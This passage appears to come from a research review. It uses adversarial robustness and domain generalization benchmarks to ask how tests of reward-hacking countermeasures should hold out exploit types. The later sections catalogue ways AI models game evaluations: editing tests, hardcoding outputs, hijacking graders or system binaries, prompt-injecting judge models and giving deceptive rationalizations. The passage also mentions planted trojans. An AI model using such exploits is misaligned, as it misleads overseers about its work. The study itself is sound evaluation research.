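| Warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |

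The classifier trained against recolouring did very well against recolouring, but the other four attacks defeated it almost every time. Training against $L_2$ changes carried over much better, and even protected against JPEG attacks more often than against $L_2$ attacks. Carryover between two attacks also depended on which one was used in training. $L_2$ training gave 46.1% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks, while $L_\infty$ training gave only 3.7% under $L_2$ attacks. Beigi and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they moved hack detectors between code and conversation.

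### How can attacks of different kinds share a score?

Raw accuracy is hard to interpret because some attacks are harder to withstand than others and their size limits use different units. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), by Kang, Sun and colleagues, introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark and a score that corrects for these differences. The benchmark's eight attacks were the three kinds of limited pixel change, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise.

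Each attack has six calibrated sizes, from barely harmful to very damaging. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the researchers started with a small size and kept doubling it until even a classifier trained against that attack fell below 40% accuracy. The score for a model $M$ under an attack $A$ is then

$$\text{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

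where UAR stands for unforeseen attack robustness. $\text{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy at size $\varepsilon_k$, and $\text{ATA}$ is the accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ itself achieves at that size. A score of 100 means that the model withstands the attack as well as models trained against it.

In this example, the first row has the benchmark's real figures for warping and the second is invented.

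| Accuracy under warping | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against warping | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Model under test | 80 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 220 |

The model scores $100 \times 220 / 402.3$, or about 55. Its average accuracy is only 37%, but training directly against warping would have reached only 67%. The same six accuracies would score 62 under the JPEG attack. The largest JPEG attack reduces even the models trained against it to 1.1% accuracy, so failing there barely lowers the score.

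The benchmark's overall score is the average UAR over the six attacks other than $L_\infty$ and $L_2$, so models can be trained on those two attacks and still be scored only on attacks they weren't trained on.

### What the score revealed

The clearest warning came from $L_\infty$ training, the most common defence at the time. As Kang and colleagues raised the size limit on the attacks used in training, robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks kept improving, but robustness to the other attacks improved only up to a point and then fell. A researcher who tested only $L_\infty$ attacks would have kept raising the limit without noticing this decline.

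But narrow training on $L_2$ attacks raised the overall score from 14.0 to 50.7. It helped against every attack except fog, even those very unlike $L_2$ changes, such as warping, snow and Gabor noise. Models trained directly against an attack, however, could score above 80 on it, and often above 90.

Adding a second attack to training helped surprisingly little. Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice the computation and scored 50.9. Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ together was worse than training against $L_1$ alone. At the largest size tested, the combination scored 62 under $L_1$ attacks and 44 under $L_\infty$ attacks, compared with 87 and 59 for $L_1$ alone. Adding $L_\infty$ attacks to $L_1$ training therefore made the model less robust even to $L_\infty$ attacks. This is some evidence against the idea that penalising more exploits will by itself produce general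 restraint, although these tests combined only two attacks.

AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations and uses no attacks, also helped. It raised a standard classifier's score from 13.2 to 23.2. This gain was much smaller than the one from $L_2$ training, but accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly instead of falling as usual.

### A larger suite with attacks set aside for tuning

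In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues released an expanded version of the benchmark under the same title. It has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Eight form the main test, and defenders may not train on them. The other eleven are available for tuning defences, so that developers need not tune on the test.

The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy across the eight test attacks at a medium size. It doesn't require training a separate model against each attack, but it no longer shows how close a defence comes to what direct training could achieve. To check that the attacks left the images recognisable, the researchers asked people to label both attacked and clean images. People chose the right label for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the clean ones.

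A standard classifier, ResNet-50, averaged 1.6% accuracy across the attacks. $L_\infty$ training raised this to 10.0% and $L_2$ training to 13.9%, but accuracy varied widely between attacks. The $L_2$ model classified 39.7% of images correctly under the JPEG attack and 0.3% under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons, so testing without Kaleidoscope would not have revealed this nearly complete failure.

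DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, had the best score, 27.7%, despite having no adversarial training. It also classified 15.3% of images correctly under the benchmark's ordinary $L_\infty$ attack, but a stronger search for changes of the same size reduced that to zero. The eight test attacks use the same basic search method as the ordinary attack, so a better search might lower the 27.7% too. A held-out test can therefore overstate a model's robustness by leaving out an attack type or by including a weak version of it.

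### Can robustness to one attack prevent robustness to another?

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that two kinds of robustness can conflict. In their simplified task, each label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak, very noisy features each correlate very slightly with it.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.02 towards the label. An $L_\infty$ attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can shift all the weak features towards the opposite label but hardly affects the strong feature, so a model that resists this attack must rely on the strong feature. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features, which averages 200, by only 1%. A model that resists this attack must therefore rely on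 the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error rate from always guessing the same label.

The conflict between defenses was less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against $L_\infty$ attacks correctly classified 71.0% of images under that attack, but only about 19% under $L_1$ attacks. Training on whichever attack did more damage to each image gave 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either one. Without any conflict, the best possible accuracy would have been 66.2%, so covering both attacks lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

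Combining attacks also lowered accuracy. A model trained against both $L_\infty$ changes and small rotations or shifts had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker used one or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker mixed weaker versions of the two. A similar test for reward hacking would hold out combinations of exploits, since a model that avoids two exploits separately might still use parts of both.

The experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, exposed a different problem. A model trained against three attacks at once looked robust when tested with attacks that follow gradients, which indicate which way to change each pixel. Its accuracy was only 52% once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. The model had learned to ignore pixel changes below a threshold, which was a real defence against $L_\infty$ attacks. The other attacks could push a few pixels past the threshold,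 but the gradient was flat below it, so attacks that relied on gradients couldn't work out which pixels to change. Training thus reduced the measured error without producing the robustness the researchers wanted, which is close to reward hacking.

### Defending against everything a person would not notice

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace the list of attacks with one broad definition. Their perceptual adversarial training covers any change that leaves two images looking nearly the same. Since nobody can ask a person about every training image, they used a neural network as a stand-in. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's normalised internal activity for an image $x$, the distance between two images is

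$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

and the training attacker may use any change that keeps this distance small.

The researchers checked the network's distance against human judgement. Online workers saw an original and an altered image for a second each, with a short blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. The distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed each attack. This also gave them a common scale for matching the strengths of very different attacks.

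In the 100-category experiment, perceptual training used none of the five attacks but gave 32.5% accuracy against all five together, compared with 12.3% for $L_2$ training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to 72.6%, from 89.1% without any defence. The researchers' own strongest attack, which searched the whole space of barely visible changes, reduced accuracy to 2.4%, so the protection against the five attacks did not extend to everything the definition covered.

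Kaufmann and colleagues later tested perceptual training on their eight attacks, where it scored 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for the best model trained on simple pixel changes. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported a much larger lead on unseen attacks, with average accuracies of 46.4% and 31.5%. The two papers used different models and attack sizes, so the comparison is rough, but the defence did best on the kinds of attack that its designers had used to validate their measure of distance. Adding a penalty on how much an attack can change the model's internal features raised the defence's score from 26.2% to 29.5%.

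### Attacking the model's internal activity

For language models, it is less clear what a small change to an input would be. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied the perturbation $\delta$ to the model's internal state instead of its input. If $f$ is the first part of the network and $g$ the rest, ordinary adversarial training computes $g(f(x + \delta))$, while latent adversarial training computes $g(f(x) + \delta)$. They hoped that many different inputs cause failures through similar internal states, so that training on perturbed states would protect against inputs nobody had thought of.

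The first test of latent training used image classifiers and 18 held-out attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. Latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. The pixel training made most models less robust to the held-out attacks. For a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, the advantage of latent training was only about 1%.

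The largest model was Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers first taught it some harmful text and eight trojans, which are hidden trigger words that produce a planted response. They then trained it only on harmless text, with and without disturbances, and measured how much it forgot of the harmful text and the trojans. Latent training was better at removing the harmful text but worse at removing the trojans on one dataset, and better at removing the trojans on another. Every method strengthened the trojans under some settings.

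Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also found it hard to choose the size of an internal disturbance in a principled way or to interpret a given size. They chose which layer to disturb by comparing ordinary performance and performance under attack across layers. If they used the test attacks for this comparison, those attacks were not completely held out.

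*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later variant that aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. The developer has to specify the behaviour but not the inputs that cause it. Preventative steering applied a related idea to reward hacking in the number puzzle, but it only partly worked.

Testing a defence on attacks chosen in advance can give misleading results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that language model defences evaluated on fixed attacks did much worse against attacks adapted to those defences.

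There is still no good theory of which held-out attacks a defence will withstand. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, noted that few researchers had studied the problem and that a defence's robustness to one attack gave little indication of which others it would withstand.

### How far does the analogy with reward hacking go?

The lesson about measurement applies well to reward hacking. $L_\infty$ training kept improving robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks while robustness to other attacks fell, much as a penalty can eliminate test editing while hardcoding increases. The numbers transfer much less well, because attacks and exploits differ in several important ways.

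In the image experiments, an outside attacker searches for a classifier's weakness, and the classifier gets no reward when the attack succeeds. In reward hacking, the model itself finds the exploit during training and is rewarded for doing so. The image experiments therefore resemble tests where an exploit first appears after training. They provide little evidence about the blind-monitor design, where training rewards the held-out exploits.

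The difference also affects how to interpret a good result, because a classifier that passes has withstood a deliberate attack, while a language model that leaves a loophole alone may never have noticed it. Telling the model to look for exploits, as EleutherAI did, helps to distinguish a model that missed the loophole from one that noticed it and left it alone. Continuing reinforcement learning with the held-out loophole open and recording how quickly hacking appears would be closer to an adaptive attack.

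Greater ability may also have different effects in the two fields. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack rose from 9.8% to 19.1% within one family of image models as the models grew about sevenfold, while the attacks stayed the same. A more capable language model can solve more tasks honestly, but it can also find more exploits. Tests on small models could therefore make larger ones look better or worse than they are.

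Reward hacking should be an easier problem than adversarial attacks in one respect. The conflict between defences that Tramèr and Boneh described arises because each defence needs features that the other attack can destroy. Exploits don't seem to conflict in this way, since a model avoids all of them if it solves the task honestly or admits that it can't. But the intended behaviour is sometimes less clear in reward hacking. An image of a dog still shows a dog after an attack, whereas someone could argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro was using the intended method when it ran the reference solution.

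Exploits also have no natural measure of strength. A researcher can double the size of a pixel change, but can't say how much stronger editing a test file is than hardcoding an output. So a lower hack rate on one exploit type than another might mean that restraint carried over better, or just that the exploit was harder to find or less useful. Researchers could vary how visible a loophole is, how many steps it takes, or how much honest work it saves. Thaman's harder tasks varied the amount of work saved.

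An untreated model's hack rate is another rough way to calibrate exploit strength, similar to asking people how often they notice an altered image. Researchers could choose trained and held-out exploits that the untreated model uses about equally often. Alternatively, they could adapt the UAR score by comparing a countermeasure with direct training against each exploit. Either scale would depend on the model, so an exploit that was weak for one model could be strong for its successor.

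## What did domain generalization benchmarks find once tuning was made strict?

Domain generalization, another branch of computer vision, holds out types of data, whereas adversarial robustness research held out types of attack. A model trains on several domains, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and researchers then test it on a new one, such as sketches. The model sees no sketches during training, not even unlabelled ones. It fails when it has learned something that holds only in the training domains, not because of an attacker.

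By 2020 researchers had published dozens of specialised methods for domain generalization and reported that many of them beat ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under identical conditions and found that the specialised ones had almost no advantage.

### Ordinary training against eight specialised methods

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, minimises the error over examples from all the training domains. Many specialised methods add a second term:

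$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{d} \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^d),\, y_i^d\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Here $x_i^d$ and $y_i^d$ are an image and its label from domain $d$, $n_d$ is the number of examples in that domain, and $\ell$ is the error of the model $f_\theta$. The term $\Omega$ measures how differently the model treats the domains, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training.

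In rough terms, four of the eight specialised methods (CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN) train the model to produce similar internal features across domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to learn features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of examples from two domains, and MLDG simulates the shift from some domains to others during training.

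Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven image datasets, hiding each domain in turn and training on the rest. For every method, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate or $\lambda$ that researchers fix before training. They repeated the study three times with fresh random choices so that a lucky search could not decide the ranking. They trained 45,900 networks and released the software as DomainBed.

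The table shows accuracy on the hidden domains when the researchers chose settings using only the training domains.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Ordinary training | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How a digit's colour relates to its label | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Source of the photos | 77.4% | 78.7% |
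| PACS | Photo, art, cartoon or sketch | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product picture or photo | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 67.8% |

The last column overstates how well the specialised methods did, because it reports the best result from any of the eight on each dataset. No single method beat ordinary training by more than 0.2 points on average.

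Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where they compared the two. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. Some of the gains in earlier papers therefore probably came from comparing new methods with weak baselines.

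The conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), covered fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models, with much the same result. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and no improvement was statistically significant. For RSC, one of the added methods, the original paper had reported 87.8% on PACS, against 85.5% for ordinary training in DomainBed. RSC had no such lead on average when it was run under the same conditions as the other algorithms.

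Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the methods tied with ordinary training partly because most of them can be made to behave like it by turning down their extra term. A search that finds such a setting will at least roughly match the baseline. The experiments show that the methods gave no reliable benefit when researchers chose the settings fairly, but they don't rule out that some setting would help.

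### Three rules for choosing a model

A search leaves the researcher with 20 models, and the result depends on how they choose one. Many earlier papers did not describe their rule. DomainBed compares three:

- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of each training domain and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on those examples. This assumes that the hidden domain resembles the training domains.
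- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each setting several times, leaving out a different training domain each time, and keeps the setting with the highest average accuracy on the domains left out. It then retrains on all of them. This assumes that the hidden domain differs from the training domains in the way they differ from each other.
- Test-domain validation keeps the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the hidden domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method.

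| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

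The choice of validation rule affected scores more than the choice of training method. Switching from leave-one-domain-out to test-domain validation raised the score of ordinary training by 5.1 points, while replacing ordinary training with another method never raised the score by as much as one point.

Leave-one-domain-out did worst, which is surprising because it imitates the real test most closely. Ordinary training scored lower with it than with training-domain validation, and about four fifths of that drop came from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so with one held out for testing and another for validation, each validation run trains on a single domain. Leave-one-domain-out probably needs more domains to work well.

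### How does choosing on the test domain create a gain?

Colored MNIST shows the mechanism. Each digit is red or blue, and the model has to predict one of two labels. The digit's shape predicts the label about 75% of the time in every domain. In two of the domains, colour predicts the label better than shape does on average, but in the third the relationship reverses, so a model that follows colour is right only about 10% of the time. Suppose a researcher holds out the third domain to evaluate IRM.

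1. The researcher trains 20 IRM models with different settings, including penalty weights anywhere from 0.1 to 100,000.
2. Some settings leave the model relying on colour, and others push it towards shape.
3. On examples from the training domains, the models that follow colour look best. An honest rule therefore tends to choose one of them, and it fails on the hidden domain.
4. On examples from the hidden domain, the models that use shape look best. The researcher picks one of those.
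5. The paper reports that model's accuracy next to the accuracy of ordinary training, which the researcher tuned on the training domains.

Averaged over the three choices of hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% with test-domain validation and ordinary training scored 52.0% with training-domain validation, an apparent gain of 18.2 points for IRM. When both methods used test-domain validation, ordinary training scored 58.5%, which reduced the gain to 11.7 points. When both used training-domain validation, IRM scored 0.2 points lower than ordinary training.

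More than a third of the apparent gain comes from giving only one method access to the test domain. The other 11.7 points arise because IRM does ignore colour at some settings, but the researcher could find those settings only by looking at the supposedly unseen domain. A method with an extra hyperparameter can also gain more from this kind of access.

The best of 20 noisy scores will usually be too high, but this kind of luck matters less here because DomainBed chooses on a fifth of the hidden domain's images and reports accuracy on the rest. Papers that choose and report on the same images would add this error to the error from tuning on the hidden domain.

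### A second check on realistic data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted whether some of their own datasets were realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could collect labelled cartoons. For *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten datasets from problems where people do face new domains. The tasks include finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, identifying animals in photos from new cameras, and completing code from new software repositories. Some datasets instead test whether a model does well on every group it saw in training, including the rarest. One model for classifying land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa.

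On all ten datasets, ordinary training did substantially worse outside the training distribution than inside it, and the existing specialised methods did not close the gap. So the disappointing results in DomainBed were not just due to toy data.

Koh and colleagues excluded datasets where the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance, as when predicting the sentiment of reviews by new users. WILDS therefore can't show how often new domains hurt performance, but every dataset in it has a drop that a method could try to reduce. The researchers also warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another, citing a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

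### Do these benchmarks test the failure they are meant to test?

The usual worry in domain generalization is that a model relies on a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model learned to detect the tube, so it could miss untreated patients.

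On many benchmarks, however, models that are more accurate inside the training distribution are also more accurate outside it, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern is a warning sign that a benchmark may not detect reliance on shortcuts. If the shift between distributions made a shortcut harmful to accuracy, models that relied on it more would do better inside the training distribution and worse outside it, and the pattern would disappear. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut. Most of the leading datasets they audited show accuracy on the line, so a good score on those datasets is weak evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts.

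This objection changes how to read DomainBed's results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where the domain changes how images relate to labels. On the other six, ordinary training may have tied with the specialised methods because there was little for those methods to correct. But the Colored MNIST results give little evidence that the methods work. None of them beat ordinary training under training-domain validation. MMD, MLDG and IRM beat it under leave-one-domain-out validation, but the best of them reached only 42.6%, which is worse than guessing at random between the two labels.

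Whether adding a training domain to Colored MNIST helps depends on how colour correlates with the label in that domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) tested this by holding out the domain where the usual correlation is reversed. When the added domain had the usual correlation, accuracy on the held-out domain stayed far below accuracy on the others. Adding a domain with a reversed correlation closed most of the gap. But its reversal was nearly the same as the held-out domain's, so the result resembles testing on an exploit type when training included a near-copy of it.

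Averaging over a whole test set can also hide the failure. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the test examples for subsets where models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. On the held-out Terra Incognita camera, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.89 over all the images, but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. For chest X-rays, it was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 on a subset containing more than 70% of it. On PACS, they found only a small subset of this kind.

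A search for bad subsets will tend to find some, so the researchers selected each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets were not simply the hard images. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the two groups had different architectures.

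Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a correlation can harm the people in the affected subset even if it holds across a whole realistic test set. The opposing view is that such a correlation isn't spurious, and a model may as well use it. For reward hacking, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues seem right, since a model that always uses one particular exploit is still a problem even if its average hack rate is low.

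*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measures the problem in a text-classification experiment where an actor cue tended to appear with one of the two labels.

| Test examples | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

With each row weighted equally, ordinary training averages about 73% and IRM about 70%, so the model that relies on the cue gets the higher pooled score. As the penalty weight rose from 10 to 75, the accuracy lost to a misleading cue fell from 14.6 points to 6.1, but pooled accuracy also fell, from 74.5% to 72.6%. A researcher who chose the weight by pooled accuracy would have picked the setting that relied most on the cue, even with access to the test data.

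A suite of held-out exploits could be misspecified in a similar way. If the held-out types are too close to the trained ones, even a narrow patch will score well on both. Researchers could check for this by including a countermeasure they know to be narrow, such as a penalty whose monitor flags only edited tests. If that countermeasure scores well on the held-out types, the suite can't be used to distinguish a narrow patch from a general disposition against reward hacking.

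### Had the models already seen the unseen domain?

DomainBed started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, for all but its two datasets of digits. Later methods mostly start from stronger models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web, where there are plenty of sketches and cartoons. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that the standard definition of the problem does not mention pretrained weights, so a model can be pretrained on images from the hidden domain without breaking any rule. They suggest starting from self-supervised weights, which are pretrained without labels, and testing each model on several hidden domains.

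Mayilvahanan and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) tested how much this exposure matters. They filtered LAION, a huge set of web images, into one collection of natural images and another of renditions such as drawings, then trained CLIP models on each collection separately. These models generalized to the other domain about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to new domains.

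Other evidence suggests that pretraining does more than expose the model to the test domain. *Feature contamination* (2024) compared the internal features of CLIP with those of an ordinarily trained network on PACS. CLIP's features clearly separated the training and test domains, while the ordinary network's features mixed them. A model that represents a picture's style separately from its content might more easily ignore the style. Unlike the experiment with filtered data, this comparison did not control what CLIP had seen, so it is weaker evidence about the cause.

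*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) takes a more practical approach and splits the test images by how well the pretrained model already matches them to their class names. Success on the poorly matched images is better evidence that a method adds something beyond pretraining. Language models pose the same problem, since their pretraining data may already have described an exploit.

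### Did anything beat ordinary training?

Scores have risen a great deal since DomainBed. On Terra Incognita, where ordinary training scored 47.2%, HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists methods at 61% to 70%. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists top DomainNet scores of 62% to 66%, compared with 41.2% in DomainBed, and most of these top entries start from CLIP.

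The newer entries use larger or newer networks, so these comparisons are not like for like. One pair on the Terra Incognita list is closer to a fair test because both entries use the same network. The method GMDG scores 60.7% alone and 65% with SWAD, which averages the model's weights over the course of training. This is a useful gain, but researchers could also add weight averaging to ordinary training.

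Larger gains have come from letting methods use data from the test domain, which domain generalization forbids. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used a small number of unlabelled test-domain examples and beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, where the background misleads the classifier, and by 49.5 points on CelebA, a dataset of faces. The equivalent for reward hacking would be a countermeasure that trains on tasks containing the held-out loopholes, without labels marking which attempts were hacks.

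*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is the closest parallel to testing on held-out exploit types. It tested vision-language models on images with misleading cues, splitting training and test data by type of cue rather than by image. It then replaced part of the training data with ordinary examples to vary the number of cue types while keeping the amount of data fixed. Two open models were more accurate on unseen cue types when they were trained on more types.

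This is more encouraging than the image-attack experiments, where adding a second attack to training helped very little. But both models became less accurate on images with no misleading cue. They may have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is itself a shortcut. A model trained against many exploit types could similarly tend to avoid legitimate steps that resemble hacking, so a test needs to include tasks with no loophole.

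### Three lessons for exploit tests

Researchers should tune the plain baseline as thoroughly as the countermeasure. If they try 20 combinations of penalty size and monitor threshold, they should also try 20 settings of ordinary reinforcement learning, varying the learning rate, training length and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The drift penalty is especially important to vary because it may explain the whole drop in code gaming that Beigi and colleagues saw with a sycophancy-trained detector.

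A study should state the rule used to choose the final model. Ward and colleagues reported theirs for the number puzzle, so readers can see why the rule, which resembles training-domain validation, favoured a model that had switched to unflagged hacks. The rule also has to account for honest performance, or it may select a model that has learned nothing. One option is to choose the setting with the lowest hack rate among those whose honest success is within two points of the best.

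Researchers with 13 trained exploit types could choose a model without looking at the held-out types by using a version of leave-one-domain-out validation. They would train without each of the 13 types in turn, choose the setting that best reduces hacking on the omitted types, retrain on all 13, and only then test on the held-out types. With 20 settings, that takes 260 training runs before the final one. Dividing the types into four groups and omitting one group at a time reduces this to 80. The method's poor results on Colored MNIST are a reason for caution, but it had only two domains to use there, far fewer than the 13 types here.

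Researchers who tune on the held-out types can still publish the result as an estimate of what the method could achieve with perfect tuning, provided they label it as such and give the baseline the same access. Yu and colleagues note that test data can also influence the range of settings a researcher decides to search, even under DomainBed's rules. A team that knows from an earlier paper which penalty size worked on the held-out exploits has in effect looked at them, so it should choose its search range using only the trained types.

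## How should exploits be sorted and split between training and testing?

Researchers have to decide what counts as one exploit type before they can hold one out, and the published taxonomies disagree. Suppose a countermeasure covers editing the tests and the held-out exploit is hardcoding. Thaman puts these in separate categories. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which merges eleven public datasets of reward hacks, puts both under "evaluation gaming" and gives overwriting the grading code its own category. The same experiment would therefore test a new category under Thaman's taxonomy but only a new variant under *RH-Detect*'s.

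Editing the tests can reasonably be grouped with manipulating the grader, because the model changes something outside its own solution, or with hardcoding, because the scoring code still runs unchanged. The result of a held-out test depends on which similarity the model has learned to react to, and researchers can't know that in advance.

### What do the published taxonomies sort by?

Thaman sorts exploits by how an agent gets around the evaluation. The most common kind in Thaman's benchmark was skipping required steps, which made up 31% of exploits.

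*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 hacked attempts by three models on 331 computer-terminal tasks. Its eleven labels describe different aspects of an attempt. "Binary hijacking" describes the method of replacing or patching system programs. "Hollow implementation" describes the resulting code, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. This label applies to 2,243 attempts (62%). "Deceptive rationalization" describes how the model presented its exploit.

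*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) has the most detailed taxonomy, with 54 subcategories in ten groups, arranged by the part of the job that the model exploits. Its benchmark, TRACE, uses this taxonomy to test whether language models can spot hacks in coding conversations.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, classify flaws in benchmarks instead of hacks. They built BenchJack, a coding agent that searches a benchmark for weaknesses and writes a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. One flaw can permit several hacks. For example, a model that shares a workspace with the grader may be able to edit the tests or change the scoring code.

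Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) sort exploits by scope in *Aligning Autoresearch*. Their dataset, HackBench, contains transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. Six of its eight exploit classes could occur on almost any task, while the other two depend on how a particular task measures success.

| Taxonomy | Classes |
|---|---|
| Thaman's benchmark | Leaked answers or metadata; tampering; skipping required steps; gaming the output parser or a proxy metric; special-casing visible checks; disrupting the evaluation |
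| Terminal Wrench | Hollow implementation; spoofed output; constraint loophole; reading the verifier or answers; binary hijacking; oversimplified method; tampering with shared inputs; keyword gaming; spoofed metric; weakened security; deceptive rationalization |
| TRACE (the ten groups) | Test modification; test-case targeting; coverage gaming; complexity gaming; degenerate implementation; style manipulation; information leakage; tool abuse; runtime manipulation; resource exploitation |
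| BenchJack | Poor isolation; answers shipped with the test; running the agent's code in the evaluator; prompt injection of a judge model; weak string matching; gaps in the evaluation logic; trusting untrusted output; excessive permissions |
| HackBench | General: fabrication; grader hijack; label leakage; omission; substitution of an easier model or dataset; skipping the work. Task-specific: overfitting to the test distribution; exploiting the measurement |

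Broader schemes don't settle how to split exploits either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because rewards and constraints define a task together. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues (a different group from BenchJack's) sort exploits by what the model exploits, such as surface features of an answer, the evaluator or the environment. They place both test rewriting and reward tampering at the environment level, so training on one and holding out the other would stay within a single level of their scheme.

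### How do researchers make and check the labels?

Fixed rules are the most repeatable way to sort exploits. Thaman's software replays the log of each run and applies rules such as counting any change to a protected file as tampering. Thaman then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. The rules missed nothing in that sample and wrongly flagged three runs, in which the agent listed a folder but did not use what it found.

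Bercovich and colleagues relied more on judgement. They ran over 40,000 attempts with a prompt telling the model to look for ways past the verifier. A language model classified the attempts, and people spot-checked the results.

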